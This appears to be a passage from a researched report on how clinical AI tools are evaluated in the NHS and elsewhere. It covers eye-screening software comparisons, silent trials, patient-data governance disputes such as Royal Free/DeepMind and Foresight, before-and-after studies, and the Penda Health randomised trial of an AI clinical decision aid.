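NEC's product caught nearly everything partly because it flagged three in four visits, so it would save the graders little work. EyeArt caught almost as much while flagging under half. DRISTi flagged half the visits but caught less than OphtAI, which flagged a third. All eight products had the CE mark, the European certificate for selling a medical device, so the NHS could not have chosen between them on the certificate alone.

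The NHS expects its human graders to detect more than 85 per cent of referable disease, and MONA and Retmarker fell just short. Most of the cases the products missed were of the mildest referable grade. Every product detected at least 95.8 per cent of cases in the two more serious grades.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the software did as well as the first human grader or better on serious disease, but this depends on what counts as the grader detecting a case. First graders marked 95.8 per cent of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous kind, as needing referral. They found at least some damage in 98.4 per cent of these cases, and in the NHS a more senior grader looks at every eye in which the first finds any damage. The software also only had to flag some damage, so the 98.4 per cent figure seems the closer comparison. Five of the eight products fell below it, by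 at most 2.6 percentage points.

The study's answer key slightly favors the human graders, as the researchers acknowledge. When the first human grader sees no disease, a senior colleague checks only one case in ten, so the first verdict usually becomes the official answer. If the software then finds disease that the grader missed, the study counts it as a false alarm.

The team sized the study to measure detection of proliferative disease about equally well in the three largest ethnic groups. For serious disease, each product's detection rate typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, and the team found no systematic bias. Each product's gaps still matter, though, because a hospital buys only one. For referable disease as a whole, DRISTi and Retmarker had detection rates about seven percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients, while EyeArt and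 MONA had slightly higher rates for Black patients.

Age made a bigger difference for some products. MONA detected 88.5 per cent of referable disease in people aged 30 to 44 but 76.2 per cent in those aged 75 and over. These figures leave out visits at which the human graders could not read the images, often because of a cataract. If those visits count as cases the software should flag, MONA's detection rate among the oldest patients drops to 59.1 per cent, while EyeArt's is still 96.8 per cent. If a product classes an unreadable photograph as a healthy eye, a patient who needs to see a doctor could go home without a referral.

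### The companies that stayed away

The researchers invited 25 companies to submit their software within 15 months, but 17 did not take part. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some of the 17 may have feared poor results, and that the companies that took part may have developed their products on similar patients.

The absence of 17 of the 25 products limits any claim about the market, but the eight tested can still be compared because they faced the same images under the same rules. Six of the eight met the 85 per cent standard. If all the absent products would have failed, only 6 of the 25 (24 per cent) are good enough, and if all would have passed, 23 (92 per cent) are. The study provides no evidence of where the true share lies within that range.

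Companies may also have stayed away for reasons other than fear of failure. Digital Diagnostics did not take part, and its product has more evidence behind it than most. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial of the product and data from after it went on sale. A company with that much evidence may see little to gain from a test that could take over a year to set up.

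A company that expects to do well can at least use the result in its marketing. NEC Software Solutions' *NEC Health's AI algorithm validated in landmark Lancet study* does this, and also promotes the company's records software, which the London programme already uses. However, marketing doesn't give less confident companies a reason to take part, and theirs are the products a safety evaluator most needs to test. A public health system can put more pressure on companies because it is their main customer. The NHS could refuse to buy any eye-screening product that had not been tested on the platform.

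It could also rerun the test whenever a company changes its model, which would be much quicker than repeating a trial. The images would need replacing from time to time, because a company that submits many versions and keeps the one that scores best will gradually fit its product to the test, even if it never sees the images.

### Silent testing

The London comparison was a form of silent testing, in which an AI system runs on live or stored cases while its output is hidden from those giving care. Stored cases suit eye screening because the photograph is complete when the software receives it. A tool that monitors ward patients for deterioration has to work with a record that is still being filled in. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at nine and types it in at noon, the stored record may show a nine o'clock reading that software could not have used until noon. A test on live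 cases, usually called a silent trial, exposes this sort of problem.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its developers measured it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live cases, so doctors would have received advice no better than chance if the hospital had put it into use straight after development. The team found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

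A silent trial can also show whether the software can handle the hospital's data feeds and how many alerts a given threshold would produce. *Artificial intelligence in context* adds local fairness checks to these uses and argues that hospitals use silent trials too little. It introduces CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance for such trials.

Neither stored records nor silent trials can show what staff would do with the output. In the eye programme, graders would see only the images the software had flagged. They might become more alert, because more of the eyes they see are diseased, or they might trust the flag and look less carefully. Nobody would look at the other images, so a case the software missed could go undetected until the patient's next visit, one or two years later. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as a preliminary step, but holds that the ideal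 evaluation measures outcomes and safety in patients whose care the tool can affect.

The outcomes in a silent trial can also mislead, because they come from care given without the tool. If the software predicts that a patient will collapse, but a nurse independently notices the same signs and treats the patient in time, the prediction counts as a false alarm. The software may therefore look worst on wards with good nurses, where it is least needed, and evaluators cannot tell from the figures whether a warning was wrong or good nursing prevented the collapse. Evaluators also need to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger and the staff have not noticed.

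### Control, consent and opt-outs

All this work needs patient records. People who join the London programme agree to the use of their data, but a testbed that studied many tools would rely mostly on the records of people who had not been asked for consent.

Data protection law puts responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data only on the controller's instructions. The Homerton hospital trust controls the London eye images, each general practice controls its own patients' records, and NHS England controls many national collections. An evaluator who wants to follow patients from a general practice that uses an AI tool to a hospital ward may need all three kinds of controller to agree.

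Family doctors' practices may refuse access to patient records for reasons unrelated to the study. In 2026 the BMA, the doctors' union, was in dispute with the government over the family doctors' contract. The union directed practices in England to stop agreeing to voluntary data sharing for purposes other than care, partly to show how much others depend on it.

A controller in England must also satisfy both data protection law and the common-law duty of confidentiality. Data protection law requires a lawful ground for any use of personal data and a further one for health data. The duty of confidentiality forbids passing on what a patient has told a doctor unless the patient agrees, a law allows it or there is an overriding public interest. Doctors can usually assume agreement when they share information for the patient's own care. For research without consent, the usual route is section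 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which lets the Health Research Authority set the duty aside after taking advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group.

Patients can register a national data opt-out, which is meant to stop the use of their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out has exceptions, and the NHS does not apply it to data that it considers anonymous. Whether a patient's opt-out applies can therefore depend on how the NHS classifies the dataset or project.

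For example, a Leeds hospital trust asked NHS England for data on deaths after heart valve replacement. The minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) record that the application described the work as research, while NHS England's own form described it as service evaluation. Service evaluation assesses existing care, and UK rules do not class it as research or require research approval for it. The form gave this classification as the reason nobody had sought ethical review or consulted patients. The application also said that opt-outs would not apply, but the privacy notice for those data exempted audits, not research of this type. The group declined to support the application until it was clear whether the work was research or service evaluation. A testbed would face the same question for every product, and evaluators short of time would have a reason to choose "service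 evaluation" because it avoids the need for research approval.

The group includes outsiders as well as NHS England staff, but it only advises. An NHS England official makes the decision.

### Secure environments and audit

A trusted research environment limits what can go wrong after a project is approved. Researchers log in and analyse the records inside it, and somebody checks their results before they are released. OpenSAFELY, which began as a platform for COVID-19 research on family doctors' records, also publishes the code that researchers run. The OpenSAFELY (2025) board notes list this among the platform's safeguards, along with family doctors' control of their data. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026) show the advisory group broadly supporting a standard route for applications to use OpenSAFELY. NHS England planned to try the route on six applications first.

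These checks work well for a table of averages, which a person can read. An AI model trained on the records is harder to check because it consists of millions or billions of numbers, and some models can reproduce parts of their training data. It makes sense to keep such a model where the records are held and release only its scores. The London platform had an easier task, since its products were already trained and only their outputs for the images mattered.

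Audits are supposed to reveal whether people kept to the terms. In 2025 NHS England followed up its audit of Our Future Health, a large research programme, by reviewing documents and holding video calls to check whether the programme had dealt with the findings. One finding remained open, and the auditors passed it to another NHS England team to monitor. Such checks are useful, but they happen after the data have been transferred.

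Even a host institution may not be clear about who can access its data. In June 2026 the National Data Guardian (2026), an independent adviser on patient confidentiality, asked NHS England to explain an inconsistency in its public statements about who had access to its new national data platform. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request* (2026) says that three engineers from Palantir, an American software company, had administrator-level access to one part of the platform, and that 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access.

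### How the US and EU rules differ

American hospitals follow the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, sets common rules for secondary use, meaning any use of health records beyond the patient's own care. Most of those rules start to apply in March 2029.

| | England | United States (HIPAA) | European Union (Health Data Space) |
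|---|---|---|---|
| Who can allow research without consent? | Health Research Authority, for confidential records | An ethics or privacy board, which may be the hospital's own | A national health data access body |
| Can patients opt out? | Yes, but not of data the NHS considers anonymous | No general right | Yes, though countries may make exceptions |
| Must analysts use a secure environment? | Increasingly, as NHS policy | No | Yes, for data on individuals |
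| Must they publish the results? | No general legal duty | No | Yes, within 18 months |

HIPAA is the most permissive of the three. A hospital that strips out 18 kinds of identifier can share the remaining data without consent or approval. Those identifiers include all dates more precise than a year, but a safety evaluator needs such dates to tell whether a warning came before or after the patient got worse. A hospital can instead share a "limited data set", which keeps dates but not names, for research under a written agreement. Hospitals can also use records to assess and improve their own care without asking patients, so the American rules, like the English ones, do not sharply separate research from evaluation. The VHA must follow HIPAA as well as other federal privacy laws, and it has its own ethics boards.

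The European design would suit an independent evaluator best. It explicitly permits the testing of algorithms, including AI systems. Once the access body has issued a permit, hospitals must supply the data even if they fear an embarrassing result, and the duty to publish makes such a result harder to hide. Nobody knows yet how quickly the access bodies will work.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

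On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed with Google that Google's AI company DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records included identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to alert staff to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The trust used the records to check that the app was safe before doctors relied on it.

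The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act (ICO, *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust*, 2017). The trust had not adequately informed patients that the test would use their data, according to the ICO's announcement, reprinted in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) lists at least four compliance failures.

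The trust had treated the transfer as part of direct care, for which it could assume consent. The ICO did not accept that this covered testing, and the National Data Guardian had taken the same view. This is the most important point for a testbed because the unlawful activity was itself a safety evaluation, and good intentions and a useful app did not make it lawful.

DeepMind replied that the trust had controlled the data throughout and that DeepMind had acted only as a processor on the trust's instructions. The ICO agreed, so it made its finding against the trust. An institution that lets a company test a product on its records should expect to be held legally responsible if the arrangement is faulty.

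The ICO imposed no fine, and A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes that Streams could keep using the data. The trust signed an undertaking to change its practices and commission an outside audit. DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* reports three recommendations for the company, one of them a minor change to an agreement. In 2021, Google announced that it was retiring Streams. A patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records they had received. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The judges held that the patients' circumstances differed too much for them to share a single claim.

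### Foresight

Foresight is a generative AI model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers trained it inside NHS England's secure environment on coded records of about 57 million people. The records contained no names and stayed in that environment, so the project avoided the most obvious fault of the Royal Free transfer. NHS England still paused the project on 29 May 2025, within weeks of its public launch.

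The dispute was over what the data could be used for. In 2020 the NHS began collecting family doctors' records for research on COVID-19. A consortium led by Health Data Research UK, a research charity, had an agreement to use them for work on the virus and heart disease. Foresight ran under that agreement as project 78, and its title referred to patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic". The BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known that anyone was using the records to train an AI model. According to *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, a report in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, the two bodies asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in the RCGP (2025) statement that family doctors wanted to be sure nobody was using data "beyond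 its scope".

NHS England answered that strict controls had kept the data secure, and agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. The health minister Baroness Merron defended the approval process, telling Parliament that each project had needed the consent of the consortium's oversight board and of the NHS England representative on it (Merron, 2025, *NHS*). Ten days later, she confirmed that NHS England's independent advisers had reviewed the overall agreement several times but had not reviewed the individual projects (Merron, 2025, *Medical Records*).

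This largely supports the doctors' complaint. The advisers had given a broad approval, and it covered a project that few people would have had in mind in 2020. A testbed would have the same weakness if it got one general approval and then added products year after year. A standing agreement saves time, but somebody outside the project still needs to look at each new use.

The campaign group medConfidential made a broader complaint to the ICO in July 2025. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that the records were still personal data, because replacing a name with a code leaves the rest of the record unchanged. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew them could find the rest of her history. ICO guidance treats coded data of this kind as personal. Keeping the records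 in a secure environment reduced the risk, but the group is also concerned about patients' rights. If the data are personal, patients are entitled to know about this use and may be able to object.

medConfidential also says that NHS England ended the consortium's separate approval route in June 2025 and sent its pending projects to the advisory group, which declined to support most of them. The group is a fierce critic of both organisations, but it cites published minutes for this.

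Since then the institutions have said little in public. In August an official gave the advisers a spoken update on Foresight in a confidential session (NHS England, *AGD minutes*, 2025). In September the ICO answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model but withheld part of the information (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

In 2026 the researchers posted a preprint about the model. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no results because the team had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. The group says that the project has not been submitted for fresh approval and that the report of the investigation does not seem to be public. It also asks what the team's 2025 claims about the model's promise were based on. Without released results, nobody outside the environment can answer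 that, and the model's accuracy, like the lawfulness of its training, is hard to judge.

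## Before-and-after studies of AI in the NHS

Tests on stored records measure only the software's output. Evaluators have to follow a tool in use to learn what staff do with that output and what then happens to patients. The simplest way is a before-and-after study, which compares a hospital's results before and after it switches the tool on. No hospital has to go without the tool or accept random assignment. Evaluators chose this design for most of the NHS's largest programme of independent AI evaluation so far.

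### The AI in Health and Care Award

The AI in Health and Care Award ran from 2020 to 2024 and allocated more than £100 million to AI projects at stages from early design to use across many sites. In the first two rounds, thirteen products received funding for multi-site use, and each had an independent evaluator, such as a university or an NHS support unit. The products included software that reads mammograms, a wearable patch that detects irregular heartbeats, and a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments.

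NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world artificial intelligence (AI) evaluations* (2024) reviews how the evaluations went. Evaluators had to cover eight domains: safety, accuracy, effectiveness, value, fit with the sites, implementation, feasibility of scaling up, and sustainability. An advisory group checked their designs. Its members included academics and people from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices are worth paying for.

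Every evaluation had to address safety, but the safety domain covered only the main risks and how people were managing them. Evaluators could cover much of this from documents, without counting harmed patients. The balance of shared questions listed in the review suits a buyer better than a safety evaluator. All 13 evaluations examined whether the product made economic sense, while seven examined how safe it was, seven examined whether it affected patients' outcomes, and two examined differences between demographic groups.

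### Why only two evaluations were randomised

The evaluators planned only two of the 13 studies as randomised trials, and both randomised whole sites. The other 11 were before-and-after studies, some with a comparison hospital that did not have the tool.

NHS England gives several reasons for using before-and-after studies. Some hospitals had installed the products before the Award began, so evaluators could not randomise them. Some project teams didn't want to delay a rollout for a trial. Before-and-after studies were also less disrupted when a hospital dropped out, and they let companies update their software during the study. NHS England recommends that future programmes encourage such designs.

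Researchers cannot randomise access to a tool that hospitals already have, but the other reasons for choosing a before-and-after study over a randomised trial are weaker than they seem. Model updates, for example, complicate any study design. If a company retrains its model halfway through a before-and-after study, the "after" figures combine results from two versions. A randomised trial can allow for updates by comparing hospitals that have the current version with hospitals without the tool.

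The reluctance to wait arose partly because the programme's managers appointed evaluators after choosing the projects, by which time the companies had decided where and when to deploy. NHS England acknowledges that this sometimes limited the choice of sites, the time for collecting data and the feasibility of randomising. Appointing evaluators earlier seems a better response than giving up on randomisation.

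The recommendation also came before most of the results. Unity Insights, a consultancy that was evaluating two of the products at the time, gathered the material for the review between October 2022 and March 2023. Only four of the 13 projects had interim results by then, so it was too early to tell whether the before-and-after studies would give clear answers.

### How a matched control site helps

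Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that double-checks chest scans. Radiologists make serious errors on 300 of 10,000 scans in the six months before the tool arrives, and on 210 in the six months after. A simple before-and-after study would attribute the 30 per cent fall in errors to the tool.

But in the same month, the region paid for extra evening radiologists at all its hospitals, which meant tired staff no longer had to read scans late at night. Brook, a similar hospital nearby, got the extra radiologists but not the tool.

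| | Errors before | Errors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby (tool and extra staff) | 3.0% | 2.1% | −0.9 points |
| Brook (extra staff only) | 3.2% | 2.3% | −0.9 points |

Brook's change is an estimate of how much Ashby's error rate would have changed without the tool. Subtracting it from Ashby's change gives −0.9 − (−0.9) = 0, so the new staff account for the whole improvement. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two hospitals' error rates would have moved in parallel without the tool, though they can start at different levels. Evaluators can partly check this assumption by comparing the hospitals' trends over several earlier periods.

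A control site can also reveal harm. If the error rate at Brook had fallen by 1.3 points to 1.9 per cent, the same calculation would suggest that the tool had caused about 40 extra errors per 10,000 scans at Ashby, even though Ashby's error rate had also fallen.

A comparison with one control hospital is still weak evidence. With 10,000 scans at each hospital in each period, chance could plausibly produce a gap of 0.6 points in either direction, so evaluators could not be confident that the difference of 40 errors was real. Brook is also a useful comparison only because it got the extra staff too. If only Ashby had hired them, Brook's error rate would have stayed at 3.2 per cent and the comparison would have wrongly credited the tool with the full 0.9 points. Randomly assigning many hospitals to use the tool or go without it would reduce this problem, because staffing changes would tend to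 balance out between the two groups.

Hospitals may also buy a tool because their performance has been poor. After an unusually bad year, a department will probably do better the next year with or without the tool, and comparing it with a hospital matched only on size and patients will not correct for that.

The Award's stroke evaluation faced the same problem as Ashby's. Brainomix's e-Stroke software helps doctors interpret brain scans and choose treatments, including mechanical thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes the clot from a blocked artery. Thrombectomies had increased by the time of the interim report, but the evaluators could not yet tell whether the software had caused the increase or whether it was part of a national rise, and the advisory group asked them to find out. Their plan included six months of baseline work and a comparison between some of the 34 sites and matched hospitals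 without the software.

Even a good control group would not have shown whether the AI itself caused any improvement. The software also let radiologists view scans remotely, so hospitals might have benefited from faster image sharing alone. The evaluators used interviews to separate the two effects. Interviews can show which features doctors relied on, but not how many thrombectomies each feature led to.

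### What went wrong in practice

Suppliers led the Award's projects, and hospitals sometimes lacked the staff or the motivation to take part. The evaluators of one product that analysed chest images planned to compare four hospitals that had the tool with four that did not. They recruited only two hospitals, which sent fewer images than expected, and were told that clinicians were not using the output in patients' care. Instead of studying real use, the team compared the software's output with clinicians' past assessments in stored records and surveyed 60 clinicians about what they would do if they disagreed with it.

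Problems with data caused many of the delays. Companies, evaluators and hospitals disagreed about who should supply the records and who should anonymise them. Some evaluators classed their work as service evaluation, but data managers would not release anything without proof of research approval. One trust was about to upgrade its record system, which could have distorted its before-and-after figures. Another evaluation ran short of cases because doctors had started ordering fewer of the heart tests it depended on.

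NHS England concludes that a multi-site evaluation needs at least two years. This includes several months for a tool to settle into routine use before anyone measures its effect, so that evaluators don't underestimate the benefit. That advice is risky for a safety evaluation, because a tool may do most harm while staff are still learning to use it and engineers are still adjusting its thresholds. Evaluators can reasonably exclude those months when they estimate the long-run benefit, but they should still count any injuries that occur during that time.

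Some evaluators brought in machine-learning specialists to examine how the companies trained their algorithms, or compared the software with clinical experts, and found levels of accuracy that differed from the companies' own figures. This is a strong argument for independent evaluation. But NHS England does not name the products, or say how large the differences were or whether the companies' figures were too high. A hospital considering buying one of the 13 therefore can't use the finding, whereas the London eye-screening study published a detection rate for every product by name.

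NHS England's *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award* page links to the lessons review but not to the evaluators' final reports, though some results have appeared elsewhere. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* is an interview study of Veye, which looks for lung nodules on CT scans. The study was part of an evaluation for which Veye's developer, Aidence, received Award money. A King's College London team evaluated three of the products, and *Lessons From the NHS AI Awards*, by Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, summarises what the team learned. Many tools performed well on their own but fitted badly into local systems, and some created more extra work than departments could handle. Inverarity and colleagues advise evaluators to check neighbouring services too. For instance, a tool that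 flags more scans might overload a clinic that doesn't know the tool is in use.

### The evaluation of the NHS AI Lab

The Award was part of the NHS AI Lab, a government programme that began in 2019. Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise* puts the Lab's initial funding at £143.5 million, while the Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* gives a figure of £170 million. In 2024, University of Edinburgh researchers and health economists from an NHS support unit evaluated the whole Lab.

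*A mixed methods formative evaluation of the United Kingdom National Health Service* (Cresswell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,021 documents and 85 interviews about the NHS AI Lab. It found that the Lab had helped to shape national policy and regulation and that some of its technologies brought high returns, but that shifting objectives, limited capacity and a poor match with services' needs had held back wider use. Documents and interviews are good evidence of how a programme ran, but much weaker evidence of how its tools affected patients.

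In *Maximising the impact of artificial intelligence in health and care*, Cresswell and Taylor describe a £1.25 million project whose tool supported urgent treatment decisions and saved an estimated £44 million across 150,000 patients. They also say that many of the Lab's projects had no baseline, which limited what anyone could conclude about their impact.

A buyer might not mind much, because at those figures the project would have covered its cost even if the tool had caused only 3 per cent of the estimated saving. Safety evaluators have no such margin, because a tool could seriously harm one patient in a thousand without anyone noticing if the earlier rate of such harm is unknown. Cresswell and Taylor also credit one project with raising the thrombectomy rate to 10 per cent of stroke patients. They don't give the earlier rate or the trend at other hospitals, although the Award's advisory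 group had asked its stroke evaluators to make that comparison.

The Edinburgh team wants future projects to be rigorously assessed, ideally through studies that follow them over time and combine quantitative data with interviews, according to Digital Health's *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025).

### AI for chest scans

In 2023, NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which provided £21 million for AI tools that analyse chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. NHS England designed the fund to put AI directly into everyday care rather than run small trials, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). A team mainly from University College London, the Nuffield Trust and the University of Cambridge evaluated the fund in two phases.

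*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, reports the first phase, which covered ten of the 12 regional networks buying the tools. NHS England had expected hospitals to start using the tools in December 2023. The first did so in May 2024, and 43 of the 66 trusts had started by June 2025. Complaints and legal challenges from losing bidders slowed the contracts. Staff were often too busy to help introduce the tools, which were supposed to ease their workload.

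The delays also limited the evaluation. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026) reports that the tools were deployed so late that the team could not study them in practice during this phase and had no time to interview patients.

In *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (2025), Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues planned the second phase as an in-depth study of three trusts with reasonably good data and a lighter study of up to nine others. Members of the team discussed the results in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where they could measure it, the software moved about 90 per cent of the images with a high suspicion of cancer up the queue. Hospitals turned these images around within 24 hours more often than less urgent ones.

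So the queue worked roughly as intended. But the comparison is between urgent and less urgent images, and a hospital without AI may also deal with urgent cases first. The number of people having follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others, and the team could not tell why.

The economic analysis compared costs and health outcomes with the tools to those just before deployment. Costs were lower and health was negligibly better. Other changes at those trusts could have affected the figures, and the cost data had gaps because the team collected them retrospectively.

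Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, who worked on the evaluation, was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' impact. Their ability to do so apparently played no part in decisions about which sites to fund. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

Eight days after the team published its findings, a randomised trial called LungIMPACT provided much clearer evidence on part of the same question. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS hospitals, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. AI prioritisation cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34 (UCLH, 2026). But referral rates, the start of treatment and the stage of cancer at diagnosis were similar in the two groups, because patients still had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic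 appointment and a meeting of specialists.

This result would have looked like a success in a before-and-after study that measured only reporting times. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends against using AI to reorder the queue for X-rays that family doctors request. The trial tested only the reordering, so the software may still be useful for double-checking X-ray readings, which many staff in the other study valued.

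### AI triage

AI triage tools sort patients' requests for care by urgency and suggest where to send them, though a person still makes the final decision. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation in the NHS* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-month evaluation by the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND Europe, due to finish at the end of January 2027. The researchers will interview patients, professionals and other experts, talk to practice staff as they work, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like.

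This is a formative process evaluation, meant to improve a service as it develops. It is not designed to compare patients' outcomes with and without AI, so it can't show whether the tools increase the number of seriously ill people sent to the wrong place. It could make that comparison possible later, because the team will also design a framework for evaluating and monitoring AI triage. The framework would be most useful if it specified the data that practices should record before they switch a tool on. Shaw and colleagues cite accuracy of roughly 48 to 90 per cent for existing digital symptom checkers, so the same AI tool could improve triage at one practice and worsen it at another.

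There may be little time to collect those baselines. Policymakers plan to build AI triage into the NHS App, and if every practice gets it at once, none will be left to serve as a control.

### Rapid evaluation or randomisation?

The Health Foundation, an independent charity, wants to evaluate new health technology quickly and on a mass scale, combining data on impact with feedback that helps staff use the technology better. It is trying this approach on ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The chest study team is evaluating the same technology in outpatient clinics and emergency departments, according to *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*.

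The argument for quick studies is that hospitals adopt AI without waiting for trials. Civil Service World reports that AI now supports one in three chest X-rays in England. Many of the problems in the NHS programmes, such as clinicians ignoring the output or trusts lacking the data to monitor a tool, were also visible without a control group. A quick study can catch these problems while there is still time to fix them.

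A quick study can't reliably detect a modest benefit or harm to patients when staffing, demand and other services are changing at the same time. A before-and-after comparison with good controls may be enough if a tool's effect is large and immediate, but many of the harms that matter in safety work are smaller and slower to appear.

The rapid evaluations have not been very rapid either. The chest team was commissioned in October 2023 and published its main results in March 2026, the same month as the trial. Slow contracts and late deployment took up much of that time and would have delayed a randomised study too.

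Randomising also need not have delayed the rollout of the chest tools, since trusts were already starting at different times. NHS England could have drawn the order by lot, much as the VA randomised the rollout of its opioid-risk software. Contract delays would have disrupted the schedule, but evaluators could still have compared trusts by their assigned start dates. The evaluators could also have interviewed staff and given quick feedback, as the Health Foundation wants.

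NHS England may get another chance to evaluate these tools. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reports that in June 2026, less than three months after LungIMPACT's results, the government promised £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every English trust by 2029. If trusts choose their own start dates, the keenest and best equipped will probably go first, and evaluators will have to work out how much of any improvement would have happened without the tools.

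## What randomised trials of AI in routine care have found

Health systems have run few randomised trials of AI tools in ordinary care. The two most instructive were of the same tool, at Penda Health in Kenya in 2025. Penda is a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, and its patients or their insurers pay for visits. But all its clinics share one electronic record, and Penda could switch the tool on for some clinicians and off for others, much as a testbed in the NHS or the VHA might.

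Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's work using GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. When the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the model the notes so far, without the patient's name. The reply appears as a traffic light, where green means no concerns and yellow means there is advice the officer may want to read. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer can always ignore the advice.

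### The first Penda study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits to the two groups. For the study, 108 doctors who knew nothing about the tool checked the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors. After a first month of getting used to the software, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18).

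That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. It also implies that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and still found one in about 49 per cent of visits with it.

The doctors rated what clinicians had written, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who asked about a patient's cough but didn't write down the answer could get a poor rating for it, unless the software had prompted her to record it. The largest improvement, 32 per cent, was in history-taking errors, as one would expect if some of the gain was in the notes and not in the care. The raters also disagreed with each other a good deal, but this is less of a worry because random disagreement usually makes a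 real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one.

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better. In the AI group 3.8 per cent did not, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60 per cent of patients had no recorded answer. The answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9 per cent) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they think they need. If so, a tool that stopped unnecessary antibiotics could score badly on patient-reported outcomes.

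The study's most useful findings are about how much clinicians used the tool. AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians who did not have access to it, so Penda could count the red alerts they would have seen. At first, clinicians in both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the software had slowed down as more people used it, and its advice was arriving late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also appointed coaches and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate in the AI group then fell to about 20 per cent, while the other group's stayed at 40.

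In the first month, before most of the energetic campaign to get clinicians to use AI Consult, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent, and chance could explain it. The headline results therefore reflect both the tool and the campaign. A hospital that bought the software without running such a campaign might get a result closer to the first month's. It should also expect longer appointments, since clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without.

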